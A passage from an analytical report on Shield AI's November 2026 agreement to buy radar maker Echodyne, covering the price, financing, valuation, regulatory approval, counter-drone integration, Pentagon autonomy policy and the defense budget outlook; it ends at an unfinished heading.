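It seems reasonable to expect the number of radar panels to grow three- to fivefold by 2030, as long as prices fall. Tenfold growth would probably require armies to fit radars routinely to ordinary combat vehicles. Kongsberg's decision to put them on its remote weapon stations is an early step in that direction, although the number of radars will depend on how many stations armies equip with them.

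## November 2026: the price and how it is to be paid

In September 2026 Shield AI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $20 billion, roughly 60% above its March valuation, according to The Information's *Defense Startup Shield AI in Talks for Valuation*. The figure came from one unnamed person who knew about the fundraising. On 5 November the company announced a valuation of $28.8 billion and the agreement to buy Echodyne.

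Shield AI will pay $4.8 billion when the purchase closes, and up to $500 million more if Echodyne meets performance targets, Stanciuc reported. Shield AI is raising $2.5 billion towards the cost, which investors will provide only if the purchase goes through.

### What Echodyne's owners get

The $500 million performance payment is about 9% of the maximum price. The targets and the deadline for meeting them are not public.

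Payments like this help when a buyer and a seller disagree about how well a company will do. Suppose Echodyne's owners expect it to sell $600 million of radars in 2028 and Shield AI expects $400 million. They can agree that the last $500 million of the price is due only if 2028 sales pass $500 million. If Shield AI puts the chance of that at 40%, it expects to pay $5 billion on average, while the owners expect the full $5.3 billion.

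They are also a common cause of lawsuits, because the buyer controls the business during the period when the target must be met. Shield AI could move Echodyne's engineers to other work, causing a missed target for reasons unrelated to radar sales. Echodyne's managers could offer big discounts to reach a sales target. It probably helps that Eben Frankenberg will keep running Echodyne and report to Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele. The companies plan no job cuts or forced moves, according to AiSeek's *Shield AI to acquire Echodyne in a $5.3 billion deal* (2026), an automated summary that cites Breaking Defense for these terms.

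Echodyne's last known valuation was $528.1 million, in June 2022, according to Forge's *Echodyne IPO*. Forge runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and estimates valuations from their legal filings. Forge's figures for the last funding round match the $135 million that Echodyne announced at the time.

| Date | Money raised | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | $15.0 million | $33.4 million |
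| May 2017 | $29.7 million | $90.4 million |
| September 2019 | $27.3 million | $207.0 million |
| June 2022 | $135.0 million | $528.1 million |

The price at closing is about nine times the 2022 valuation, and the maximum price is ten times. That is growth of 65% to 69% a year over almost four and a half years. Echodyne's market changed a great deal in that time, so the 2022 valuation is a poor guide to the company's current value, but it shows how much of the price comes from events since then.

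In that round investors paid up to $5.37 a share, which implies about 98 million shares in total. If that number has not changed, $4.8 billion comes to about $49 a share, though any shares issued since 2022 would lower that figure. The first investors, who included Bill Gates, paid $1.03 a share in 2014 and would get back about 47 times their money. In the rounds Forge lists, investors bought around 72% of Echodyne's shares, so about $3.4 billion would go to them or to whoever holds those shares now. Most of the rest would go to founders and employees.

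### The $2.5 billion, and what each provider gets for it

Shield AI is raising three kinds of money, and they carry very different risks.

| Provider | Amount and type | What the provider gets | Exposure to Shield AI's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors led by Disruptive and Innovation X Capital | $1 billion of Series H shares | About 3.5% of the company, at the $28.8 billion valuation | Full: the stake gains and loses value with the company |
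| Funds managed by Blackstone | $1 billion of structured equity | Shares with special terms, usually a set return and priority over ordinary shareholders | Limited: a loss only if the value falls very far |
| JPMorgan | $500 million of debt | Interest and repayment | Least: lenders come before all shareholders but gain nothing from growth |

Series H follows the Series G round of March. Some reports apply the name to the whole $2.5 billion. AiSeek was one of them, and it credited the money to Blackstone and JPMorgan, the two providers whose money is not in Series H. The mistake was easy to make because Shield AI's headline put the $2.5 billion next to the $28.8 billion valuation. Bishop and Cook applied the valuation only to the $1 billion of new funding.

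The difference matters most if Shield AI does badly. Suppose another company buys it for $10 billion in a few years. JPMorgan takes its $500 million first, then Blackstone takes its new $1 billion and the $500 million of preferred equity it bought in March. That leaves $8 billion, before subtracting interest and Blackstone's return. The Series H investors' 3.5% share of that is $280 million, so they lose more than 70% of their money. If the buyer pays $60 billion instead, their stake is worth about $2 billion, while JPMorgan and Blackstone get the same as before.

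The actual terms could change these outcomes. Structured equity often includes a right to convert into ordinary shares, which would give Blackstone part of the gain in the $60 billion sale. Series H investors may also have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. With that right, they would recover their $1 billion even in the $10 billion sale. Such rights are common in startups, and Forge lists one for every Echodyne funding round.

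Protection of this kind makes a headline valuation too high, because investors will pay more for protected shares. A post-money valuation applies their price to every share, including the employees' unprotected shares.

Only $1 billion of the $2.5 billion is therefore an investment in Shield AI at a $28.8 billion valuation, and even that may come with protection against losses. Blackstone and JPMorgan have agreed to a much more cautious investment, based on their view that Shield AI can pay them a return. It could probably do that at half the valuation.

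Blackstone's rate of return is not public, but at 10% its $1.5 billion would cost Shield AI $150 million a year, whether the company paid in cash or let it build up. At 8%, JPMorgan's loan would cost another $40 million a year. Together these costs would equal about 35% of the revenue Shield AI projects for 2026. The company has already pushed back the date when it expects to make a profit.

All of the named investors had put money into Shield AI before. Shield AI announced in March that Disruptive and Innovation X had taken part in that month's fundraising alongside Blackstone and JPMorganChase. These investors know the company well, but Disruptive and Innovation X are also helping to set a price that more than doubles the value, on paper, of the shares they bought in March. A new investor would have been a better test of that price.

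In October, Disruptive closed a $10 billion fund for large investments in late-stage AI and defense companies, according to Stanciuc.

### The other $2.3 billion

The new financing covers $2.5 billion of the $4.8 billion Shield AI owes at closing, a little over half. It is unclear whether Shield AI will pay the remaining $2.3 billion in cash, its own shares or a mixture of the two.

Shield AI probably does not have $2.3 billion to spare. Stanciuc reported that it has raised $5.4 billion in equity so far, but that figure seems to include the $2 billion from Series H and Blackstone, which arrives only at closing. The earlier rounds come to about $3.4 billion. (This starts from the $1.1 billion that Fortune (2024) gave as the total by April 2024, less $200 million that was not equity.)

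Shield AI has already spent much of the $3.4 billion it has raised. About $2.5 billion of that came in since March 2025, and in the same period the company bought Aechelon, put $200 million of its own money into the X-BAT and roughly doubled its staff. Paying $2.3 billion in cash would take nearly all of the $2.5 billion, even if the company had spent none of it. The $250 million loan that Blackstone promised in March would help only a little. Unless Shield AI plans to raise more money before closing, it is very likely paying at least part of the $2.3 billion in its own shares.

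If the full $2.3 billion is paid in stock, Echodyne's owners will receive shares equal to about 8% of a company worth $28.8 billion. At the March valuation, that amount would have required shares equal to 18% of Shield AI. A higher valuation lets Shield AI give up a smaller stake for the same price, which is a good reason to buy a large company now.

Being paid partly in shares makes the price less certain for the sellers, because they cannot easily sell shares in a private company. If Shield AI's value halved before they could sell, their $4.8 billion would be worth $3.65 billion. The $5.3 billion figure may therefore depend partly on how Shield AI's own shares are valued, and a seller who doubted the $28.8 billion valuation should have asked for more shares or for cash.

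### What the $28.8 billion covers

The new valuation is about 2.3 times the March figure and about 53 times Shield AI's projected 2026 revenue of at least $540 million. That projection excludes Echodyne, so the second ratio is inconsistent if the valuation includes it. Mathews reported that the projection also excludes Aechelon.

It is also unclear whether the new valuation includes Echodyne. It is probably post-money, like the March valuation that Bloomberg Government reported. Shield AI receives the new money only when it acquires Echodyne, so a post-money valuation would cover the combined company.

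To find what investors think Shield AI was worth before the deal, one should subtract only the value of the new shares issued to pay for Echodyne, not the full $5.3 billion. When a company buys another at a fair price, it gains a business worth as much as the cash, new debt or new shares it gives up. Paying with cash or debt therefore leaves the total value of its shares unchanged, while paying with new shares raises the total by the value of those shares.

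| What the $28.8 billion covers | Shield AI before the deal | Multiple of projected 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Shield AI alone, before any new money | $28.8 billion | 53 |
| The combined company, with Series H as the only new shares | $27.8 billion | 51 |
| The combined company, with new shares also going to Blackstone ($1 billion) and Echodyne's owners ($2.3 billion) | $24.5 billion | 45 |

The ratio is extremely high in every row. It is fairer to compare the combined company's $28.8 billion value with combined revenue. If Echodyne sold $200 million of radars a year, that value would be about 39 times the two companies' sales, or slightly less with Aechelon's sales included.

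The new shares could also explain up to $4.3 billion of the $8.8 billion gap between the valuation discussed in September and the November valuation. The rest may be because the earlier report gave only a minimum ("at least"), or because investors raised their offer.

Nobody will have paid for a share at the new valuation until the Echodyne purchase closes. Shield AI used a similar arrangement in March, when the final part of its funding depended on approval of the Aechelon purchase. Co-founder Brandon Tseng told Mathews that the company would "re-evaluate" the financing with its investors if regulators blocked that deal, but they did not block it. If the Echodyne purchase fails, Shield AI will be left with its March valuation.

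### How the price compares with Echodyne's sales

No reliable public figure exists for Echodyne's revenue. Similarweb's *Echodyne Market Share Analysis for February 2026* (2026) gives a range of $25 million to $50 million a year, which would make the price 106 to 212 times revenue. But Similarweb mainly measures website traffic, and it attributes the revenue to Echodyne's web domains, although armies do not buy radars through websites.

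Echodyne's capacity is a better basis for estimating its revenue. Before its new factory opened in July 2026, it could make about 3,000 panels a year. At the prices Frankenberg has given, those would bring in $120 million if all were small and $480 million if all were large. The maximum price of $5.3 billion is 44 times the lower figure and 11 times the higher one. These are estimates of sales at full capacity and list prices, so actual revenue was probably lower and the true ratio higher.

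Its contracts do not narrow the range much. Even the ceiling of the Domestic Shield contract that Swagath reported is only about 5% of the purchase price.

Price and revenue figures are both available for two large purchases from the past two years. In May 2025 Motorola Solutions agreed to buy Silvus Technologies, whose radios link soldiers and drones without relying on phone towers. Motorola paid $4.4 billion, plus up to $600 million if Silvus met its targets, a structure very similar to that of the Echodyne deal. In November 2024 AeroVironment agreed to pay $4.1 billion in shares for BlueHalo, which made lasers, satellite equipment and the Titan drone detectors that JIATF-401 later ordered.

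| Company bought | Price | Annual revenue around the time of the deal | Price divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvus Technologies | $4.4 billion to $5.0 billion | About $475 million | 9.3 to 10.5 |
| BlueHalo | $4.1 billion | About $900 million | About 4.6 |
| Echodyne | $4.8 billion to $5.3 billion | Not public; $120 million to $480 million at its former capacity | 10 to 44 |

Echodyne costs slightly more than Silvus relative to sales even on the most generous assumption, that it sold 3,000 large panels a year at list price, and a lot more on any realistic one. BlueHalo is the less useful comparison because part of its business was contract research and services, which usually sell for lower multiples than products.

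The most similar deal by product is Anduril's purchase of Numerica's radar and air-defense business, which makes the short-range radars Spyglass and Spark. Janes reported in January 2025 that Anduril had not disclosed the price, so a ratio cannot be calculated.

Shield AI is paying for future sales. For the maximum price to equal ten times revenue, roughly the Silvus ratio, Echodyne would have to sell $530 million of radars a year. That is about 3,300 large panels or 13,000 small ones, well within the 30,000 the new factory could eventually make. Matching BlueHalo's ratio would require about $1.15 billion in sales, or nearly the factory's full output if it made only small panels.

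How long this takes depends mostly on the market. Suppose Echodyne sells $200 million of radars in 2026. If its sales grow 78% a year, the pace implied by Frankenberg's forecast of a tenfold rise by 2030, they pass $600 million in 2028 and the price looks ordinary. If they grow 24% a year, the pace MarketsandMarkets expects for drone detection, they reach only about $310 million in 2028, and Shield AI will have paid 17 times that. To justify the price, growth must therefore be much closer to Frankenberg's forecast, or combining the two companies must bring a large benefit.

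### Are these valuations a bubble?

A bubble is a period when investors pay high prices mainly because they expect others to pay even more. There are several reasons to suspect one here.

Defense startups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with a then-record $9.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). At that pace the full year would come to $35 billion, more than triple the 2025 total. Shield AI's own March fundraising made up about a seventh of the five-month total, if the count includes the preferred equity. Such a large increase in available money can raise the prices of companies even if they have not improved.

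Shield AI's valuation also rose by 127% in the seven months from March to November, while its sales would grow by about 43% in that time at the projected rate of 80% a year. Excluding the new shares lowers the rise in valuation to between 93% and 119%, but most of it still comes from investors paying more for each dollar of sales. Since 2024, the company has also lowered its sales forecast for 2026.

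By a rough calculation, Shield AI would have to be worth about $72 billion in 2031 for its new investors to earn 20% a year for five years, a modest goal for a risky investment. If buyers then paid ten times revenue, as Motorola did for Silvus, the company would need about $7 billion in sales, 13 times its 2026 projection. Its revenue would have to grow 68% a year for five years. At BlueHalo's ratio of price to revenue, it would need more than $15 billion in sales. Echodyne and Aechelon add to Shield AI's starting revenue, which somewhat lowers the required growth, but issuing new shares before 2031 would raise it again.

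Steele's target of $1 billion in revenue for 2028 does not fit this path very well. Shield AI's new valuation is about 29 times that target, which is still two years away.

Investors can reply that revenue is the wrong measure while the most important products are in development. X-BAT sales at the planned rate and price would supply more than half of the $7 billion. Software can add to sales at little extra cost, because another copy of Hivemind is nearly free to make. Fortune reported in 2024 that Brian Smiga of Alpha Partners, one of Shield AI's investors, had compared the company's work on flying to Tesla's on self-driving cars. The comparison is apt in at least one respect, since Tesla's share price has also been very high relative to its sales for years, and its early investors did extremely well.

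They also point to demand. Tseng told Mathews in March that countries around the world were modernizing their militaries and that the company did not expect its growth to slow. This is a serious argument, because wars in Ukraine and Iran created a real need for drones and for ways to stop them, and governments have placed orders. But a bubble can form even when demand is real. Demand for internet access was real in 1999, and most people who bought shares in network companies that year still lost money.

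Shield AI's price is also hard to defend as normal for its industry. ICEYE, a Finnish company that makes radar satellites, was valued at more than $12 billion in June 2026, about 42 times its estimated 2025 revenue of $283 million, according to Sacra's *ICEYE at $283M/year up 116% YoY*. Its sales had more than doubled in a year. Shield AI is growing more slowly, yet its new valuation is 96 times its 2025 revenue of about $300 million, more than twice ICEYE's multiple. Comparing companies within the industry also cannot show whether the whole industry is overpriced.

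On this evidence the valuation looks too high. It makes sense only if the X-BAT succeeds or Hivemind becomes standard on other companies' aircraft, and investors are paying as if at least one of these were already fairly likely. The X-BAT had not flown when they agreed to the price. The best argument for buying early is that a successful first flight and a large Navy order would make the valuation much easier to justify, and investors who wait for those would have to pay more.

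The Echodyne purchase is easier to defend than Shield AI's valuation. If Shield AI is using overpriced shares to buy a company with a working product, a new factory and customers in more than 40 countries, its shareholders are getting a good deal, and more of the risk falls on Echodyne's owners.

### What has to happen before closing

The agreement's full list of conditions is not public, but some steps are standard for a purchase of this size.

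Companies must report most US deals worth more than about $134 million to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department for antitrust review, then wait, normally for 30 days. If either agency wants a closer look, it makes a "second request" for documents. Supplying them and waiting again can take most of a year, which would rule out a closing in early 2027.

Shield AI does not sell a competing radar, so the deal removes no direct rival. Regulators are more likely to ask about supply, because Echodyne sells radars to Anduril, AeroVironment and Northrop Grumman, which compete with Shield AI for some military work. Shield AI could in theory charge these companies more, fill their orders last or learn about their plans from the orders. The Pentagon, which usually advises the antitrust agencies on defense deals, would care about this as a customer. But the companies can also buy radars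 from RADA, SRC or Robin Radar, and Shield AI could promise to keep supplying them, as it did for Aechelon's customers. A long investigation seems unlikely, though a $5.3 billion deal will attract more attention than the Aechelon deal did.

**Approval by Echodyne's shareholders.** A fairly small group of investors can usually approve the sale of a private company. The price is at least nine times Echodyne's 2022 valuation, so they have little reason to refuse unless they dislike being paid in Shield AI shares.

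Some foreign governments review changes in the ownership of military suppliers. Whether any of them must approve this purchase depends on where Echodyne has offices and how much it sells there.

The investors' money depends on the purchase, but it is unclear whether the purchase also depends on the money. If it does, Shield AI could walk away if an investor failed to pay. If it doesn't, Shield AI would still owe $4.8 billion, which it almost certainly does not have. For this reason, sellers usually insist on written commitments from investors, and often on a fee if the buyer cannot complete the purchase. No such commitments or fee have been made public for this deal.

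Echodyne's government contracts are unlikely to be an obstacle to the purchase. When a buyer acquires a contractor's shares, the contractor remains the same legal entity, so federal rules do not normally require the government to agree to a transfer of its contracts.

The Aechelon purchase took 88 days, from 26 March to 22 June 2026, when Shield AI (2026) announced its completion. The same interval from 5 November would end on 1 February 2027, which fits the company's forecast. The purchase of Silvus took about ten weeks, and that of BlueHalo took more than five months.

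*Shield agrees $5.3bn acquisition of radar maker Echodyne* (Singsit, 2026) covered the agreement the day after the announcement. By early December, no news had appeared of a closing, a change in the terms or an objection from a regulator. This is only mildly reassuring, because US agencies keep merger filings confidential and a second request often becomes public only if one of the companies mentions it.

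## The reasons given for the purchase, and the doubts

Gary Steele, Shield AI's chief executive, gave two main reasons for buying Echodyne: it strengthens Shield AI, which he divides into three fast-growing business lines, and it gives the company its first hardware that civilians can also buy. *Shield AI to acquire radar maker Echodyne to bust drones* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that Steele also said the purchase supports the company's aim of expanding into different areas of unmanned systems.

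### Steele's case

Shield AI's three business lines are autonomy software (Hivemind), autonomous systems (aircraft such as the V-BAT) and mission systems. The defense industry uses the last term for the sensors and other equipment that an aircraft, ship or base needs for a particular job. Steele said all three lines have high margins, according to AiSeek. Echodyne will join the mission systems business, which Singsit wrote would expand into counter-drone sensing and related security work.

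Echodyne's products plausibly have high margins, meaning they sell for much more than they cost to make. The antenna is a printed circuit board, and the large panels sell for about $160,000. But the company is private and does not publish its costs. High margins also don't make Shield AI profitable while it is paying to develop a fighter jet.

Steele told Bloomberg that Echodyne was a first step into "dual-use" hardware, as Stanciuc reported. He gave the Super Bowl and FIFA as examples and said "every single thing is going to need protection from drones".

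Buying Echodyne would help Shield AI diversify, because about 35% of Echodyne's sales come from outside defense. However, that share has fallen since 2022 as Echodyne has shifted towards military sales.

Sales to sports stadiums will not pay for the deal. Covering a stadium in every direction takes four large panels, which cost about $640,000 at Frankenberg's price. Equipping all 30 stadiums in the National Football League would bring in a one-time $19 million or so, less than half a percent of the purchase price. Echodyne would need sales of $530 million a year for its price, as a multiple of sales, to roughly match what Motorola paid for Silvus. That would mean selling about 830 of these four-panel sets every year. Airports, prisons and power plants are a much larger market than stadiums, although private owners in the United States cannot legally stop the drones they detect.

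### Who will run Echodyne

Frankenberg will stay in charge of Echodyne and report to Steele, and the companies plan no job cuts or forced moves. This is easy to believe for now, because Echodyne has a new factory in Washington State to staff. Bishop and Cook described the deal as Shield AI "doubling down" on the Seattle area. But the plan could still change, since buyers often wait until a year or two after closing to merge departments such as finance and sales.

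Shield AI made a similar arrangement for the simulation company Aechelon. In March, Shield AI (2026) announced that Aechelon would keep operating independently. Its co-founder, Ignacio Sanz-Pastor, would report to Steele and remain responsible for its products and customers.

### What radar and autonomy software could do together

Each company has already shown part of what a combined system would need. Echodyne's radars point remote weapon stations and lasers at drones, according to Janes, and their data can also direct cameras, according to Drastic News' *Echodyne selected as radar supplier*. Echodyne announced that the drone maker Zone 5 Technologies chose Echodyne's radar for Paladin, an autonomous drone that intercepts other drones.

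Shield AI (2026) says Hivemind had piloted 26 classes of vehicles by March 2026, including helicopters, drone boats and ground vehicles. Robotics Press' *Sagewind Capital Announces Sale of Aechelon Technology to Shield AI* describes Airbus's DT25, which uses Hivemind, as a counter-drone platform.

The rest is inference from what the products do. The simplest combination would send radar tracks to Hivemind, which would have to convert them from distances and angles measured from the radar panel into positions on the map it uses for navigation. If the panel were mounted 1 degree off, a drone 1.5 kilometers away would appear 26 meters from its real position. The software would also have to allow for delays, because a drone flying at 30 meters per second moves 15 meters in half a second.

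Hivemind could then send a camera drone to inspect the object. At 1 kilometer, the smaller ground radar, EchoGuard, can be off by about 17 meters sideways and 26 meters vertically. From 200 meters away, a camera with a 30-degree view covers about 107 meters by 60 meters, so the object should usually be in the picture. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, a 35-centimeter quadcopter would span about 13 pixels. If that isn't enough to tell it from a bird, the camera drone can fly closer.

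An interceptor needs far better accuracy because it has to hit its target or catch it in a net. The radar could guide it to the right area, and a sensor on the interceptor could take over for the last few hundred meters. Shield AI would need a suitable aircraft for this, since the V-BAT is a surveillance drone and the $27 million X-BAT is too expensive to use against a quadcopter.

The radar could also go on the aircraft. Echodyne already makes a radar for aircraft, EchoFlight, and a V-BAT carrying one could detect objects behind obstacles from above. For a radar 300 meters up and 200 meters away, a 10-meter building hides only about the first 7 meters of ground behind it. But the ground moves relative to a radar in flight, so echoes from the ground are harder to filter out, and a radar this small has a short range.

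Echodyne's current radars have too short a range to be the X-BAT's main sensor. Judging by the sample drone reading in the company's brochure, they might detect a fighter with a radar cross-section of 5 square meters at about 13 kilometers. Two jets flying towards each other at 250 meters per second each would cover that distance in 26 seconds.

### A drone that arrives in 50 seconds

Counter-drone crews also have little time. Suppose a small drone is flying towards a fuel depot at 30 meters per second, and trees hide it until it is 1.5 kilometers away. Once it appears, the crew has 50 seconds before it arrives. The times for each step in the table are plausible assumptions, not measurements.

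| Step | People do most of the work | Software does everything except the decision | Software also decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the track | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Camera turns to the object | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Identification | 12 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Decision to stop the drone | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 second |
| Launch of an interceptor | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
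| **Total** | **42 seconds** | **24 seconds** | **10 seconds** |
| Drone's distance at launch | 240 m | 780 m | 1.2 km |

When people do most of the tasks, an interceptor flying at 70 meters per second meets the drone about 170 meters from the depot. If it misses, the crew has less than 6 seconds left. When software does everything except make the decision, the interceptor meets the drone about 550 meters from the depot, which leaves 18 seconds for a second attempt.

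In this example, automating the camera, identification and launch saves 18 seconds, and removing the person from the decision saves another 14. Makers can get more than half of the time savings while a person still decides. A good reason to keep that person is that even a good classifier mistakes some birds for drones, and a system that acted on its labels without further checks would launch interceptors at them.

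Swarms are the best argument for going further, because at 15 seconds per decision, one operator could decide on only three drones before the first arrived, even if every other step were instant.

Echodyne sells its radars partly on speed. Machine learning in EchoShield, its larger ground radar, improves operators' response times, according to Military Aerospace's *Echodyne provides radar for Air Force SUADS counter-drone architecture*. Defence Industry Europe's *Echodyne selected as radar provider* quotes Frankenberg as saying that every defensive system now needs "actionable data at the range of reaction".

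Earlier detection would help at least as much as faster decisions. EchoShield's stated range of over 3 kilometers against a Phantom 4 camera drone would double the time available, to 100 seconds. Echodyne (2025) also advertises a 25-kilometer "hemisphere" of coverage for a kit that supports four EchoShields, but that figure can't apply to small drones. Objects detectable at the hemisphere's edge would mostly be crewed aircraft, because they would need about 300 times the radar cross-section of a Phantom 4 if 25 kilometers is the width, or about 4,800 times if it is the radius. Both estimates assume a 3-kilometer range against the Phantom.

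### What Pentagon policy requires of human judgment

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on how much of this may be left to software. The January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

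The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although software may find and track them and guide the weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input. It counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive makes several exceptions, including one for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks. These weapons don't need that approval, but their developers still have to test them realistically, get a legal review and allow for appropriate human judgment.

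| Function | Likely treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A radar tracks drones and an unarmed drone films them | Outside the directive, because neither is a weapon by itself |
| Software identifies a drone, an operator selects it and an interceptor homes in | Semi-autonomous, so no senior approval |
| Interceptors defend a base by themselves while an operator can stop them | Autonomous, but probably within the exception for local defense |
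| A jammer disables drones automatically | Autonomous, but probably within an exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| An X-BAT selects and attacks targets on its own, far from any base | Autonomous, so senior approval required |

Most of the base defenses that Shield AI and Echodyne might build together could therefore avoid the senior approval. An operator may select a group of targets, so one decision could also cover a whole swarm. A customer can set stricter terms, as JIATF-401 did in the $500 million contract it awarded in May, under which a person decides whether to use lethal force. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not govern police forces or foreign armies that buy the same equipment.

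### Will competitors keep buying Echodyne's radars?

Some of Echodyne's customers compete with Shield AI and may not want to depend on it for a radar. Echodyne supplies hundreds of customers worldwide, according to Janes, and most of them probably have no reason to mind the purchase. The table shows six customers publicly known to use Echodyne's radars.

| Customer | What the radar is for | Relationship with Shield AI |
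|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Surveillance towers on the US border | Competitor, although its prototype combat jet uses Shield AI's software |
| AeroVironment | Laser weapons | Competitor in drones |
| Northrop Grumman | A chain gun that shoots down drones | Some competition; it has flown Hivemind and owns part of Echodyne |
| Zone 5 Technologies | The Paladin interceptor | Also makes drones |
| Trust Automation | The US Air Force's SUADS counter-drone system | Little obvious overlap |
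| Kongsberg | Remote weapon stations | Little obvious overlap |

Anduril, which Fortune (2025) called a higher-valued and more hardware-heavy rival of Shield AI, already has an alternative to Echodyne's radars. Janes reported that Anduril planned to build the short-range radars it acquired from Numerica at its own factory. It also wanted to combine Numerica's tracking software with Lattice, its own AI platform. This strategy is much like Shield AI's, which suggests that owning a radar maker appeals to other companies in this business. With its own radars, Anduril was likely to buy fewer from Echodyne, whoever owned it.

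Trust Automation has less reason to leave, but it could do so fairly easily. Echodyne (2026) says SUADS follows the Sensor Open Systems Architecture, a set of shared technical standards that makes it easier to replace one supplier's part with another's. DroneXL (2026) reported that the Air Force had committed $20.3 million in its first order under the $490 million contract, which runs until August 2030. Most of the potential orders are therefore still to come, and another radar maker could compete to supply the radars for them.

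Price will keep many customers from leaving quickly. Switching to a larger supplier's radars would add roughly $1.4 million to $3.4 million to the cost of a four-panel system, based on the prices Frankenberg gave. Blighter and Robin Radar sell smaller radars, but a customer would still have to connect the new radar to its cameras and weapons and test them together. A cautious customer is more likely to approve a second supplier now and move its orders gradually.

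Losing customers that compete with Shield AI could be expensive, even if it happened gradually. If these customers account for a fifth of Echodyne's sales, they also account for about $1 billion of the $5.3 billion price. How much Echodyne depends on them is not public.

Shield AI explicitly assured Aechelon's customers in an announcement that Aechelon would continue "serving customers across the defense ecosystem". It is less clear what Echodyne's customers can expect. Keeping Frankenberg in charge should reassure them, but a written promise on prices, delivery times and confidential designs would reassure them more.

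Shield AI has a strong reason to keep supplying competitors fairly. Steele wants half of the company's 2028 revenue to come from Hivemind, whose customers are other aircraft makers. If Shield AI delayed a competitor's radars, every company considering Hivemind would worry about its own supply. Shield AI will also have less reason to put itself first if the new factory makes enough radars for everyone. A sudden loss of customers seems unlikely, and the bigger risk is that competitors design their next products around another radar.

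### Absorbing two companies within a year

Shield AI completed the Aechelon purchase in June 2026 and expects to close the Echodyne deal in early 2027. Over the same period, it is trying to fly the X-BAT for the first time and manage a staff that has more than doubled in a year. It also bought a flight-data analysis tool from the software company Crowdbotics, but only a few employees came with it, according to Janes.

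Echodyne will be harder to absorb than Aechelon, which mainly makes software that Shield AI can use in its own development work. Echodyne makes physical products for hundreds of customers and is moving production to a new factory while trying to increase capacity tenfold. A mistake could delay deliveries to armies that want radars as soon as possible.

Judging by its arrangements, Shield AI is answering the doubts by leaving each company's leaders in place. Frankenberg and Sanz-Pastor will both report directly to Steele. This lowers the risk of disruption and should reassure customers, but it makes the technical benefits harder to achieve. To link EchoShield closely with Hivemind, engineers will need to share plans and change each other's software, while Echodyne's other customers would prefer the two teams to work separately.

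One solution is to limit Hivemind to the data connections that every customer gets. But Shield AI could have had those by buying radars, as Zone 5 did, without paying up to $5.3 billion for the company. The purchase makes more sense if Shield AI wants Echodyne's growing sales or wants to keep a competitor from buying it. Frankenberg said publicly in June that Echodyne was open to an acquisition, so another buyer was a real possibility.

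Shield AI's record suggests that any technical benefits will take time. After Shield AI announced that Hivemind would let the V-BAT fly without GPS or communications, three years passed before Ukrainian tests of a version that could. If combining Hivemind with Echodyne's radars takes as long after closing, customers will be testing the result in early 2030.

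## After the election of 3 November 2026: the defense budget and the deal

Shield AI is paying for sales Echodyne has not made yet, and many of the likely customers are US military offices that can spend only what Congress gives them. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won solid majorities in both chambers. They oppose the large rise in defense spending that President Trump requested, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026). The new Congress takes over in January 2027, shortly before Shield AI expects to complete the purchase.

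### How Congress approves defense money

Suppose the Air Force wants $100 million for radars at its bases. The president includes the sum in a budget request for the next fiscal year, but the request is only a proposal. Fiscal years start on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in 2026.

Congress responds with two kinds of bill. The defense authorization bill sets policy, creates or ends programs, and recommends how much to spend on each. The money itself comes from 12 annual appropriations bills, one of which covers most of the Pentagon. If the authorization bill approves $100 million for the radars and the appropriations bill contains $60 million, the Air Force has $60 million to spend.

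Congress often misses the 1 October deadline for the annual spending bills. It can then pass a continuing resolution, or stopgap, which keeps agencies running for a few weeks or months at about the previous year's rate. If the Air Force had $20 million for radars last year, it could spend about $5 million during a three-month stopgap, but it normally could not start a new program or speed up production. Without either a stopgap or the annual bills, much of the government shuts down.

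Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the majority party usually needs votes from the other party. Under reconciliation, both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that sets the amounts, and the Senate can then pass the bill by simple majority. A party that controls both chambers and the White House can do this alone, as Republicans did in 2025, when they added about $150 billion for defense. In budget documents, this money is "mandatory" and money from the annual spending bills is "discretionary".

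### Where the 2027 budget stood in early December

The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027. It sought $1.15 trillion through the annual spending bills and $350 billion through reconciliation. About $50 billion of the annual money was for other agencies, so the Pentagon's request was $1.45 trillion. That is 44% more than the $1.01 trillion Congress approved for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

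The table shows how far each step had progressed. It is based mainly on Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026), and Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026).

| Step | State of play |
|---|---|
| Authorization bill | Unfinished |
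| Annual defense appropriations | A House committee approved a bill of more than $1 trillion in June, by 34 votes to 27; Senate appropriators published a draft of nearly $1.1 trillion in November |
| Stopgap | Runs out on 11 December; another, into February or March, is the most likely next step |
| Reconciliation | The House adopted a budget resolution with $60 billion for defense; the Senate did not vote on one before the election |

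The House passed the current stopgap at the start of September, as Heckman reported in *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (2026). If Congress lets it expire without a replacement, government funding will lapse for the third time in 2026. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that nobody was talking about finishing the annual bills. Trapnell reported that the White House suggested a stopgap until 31 March, while some Democrats wanted one ending in February.

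A short stopgap helps the Democrats, because they can write the final bills themselves once they control both chambers. They will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What the election changed

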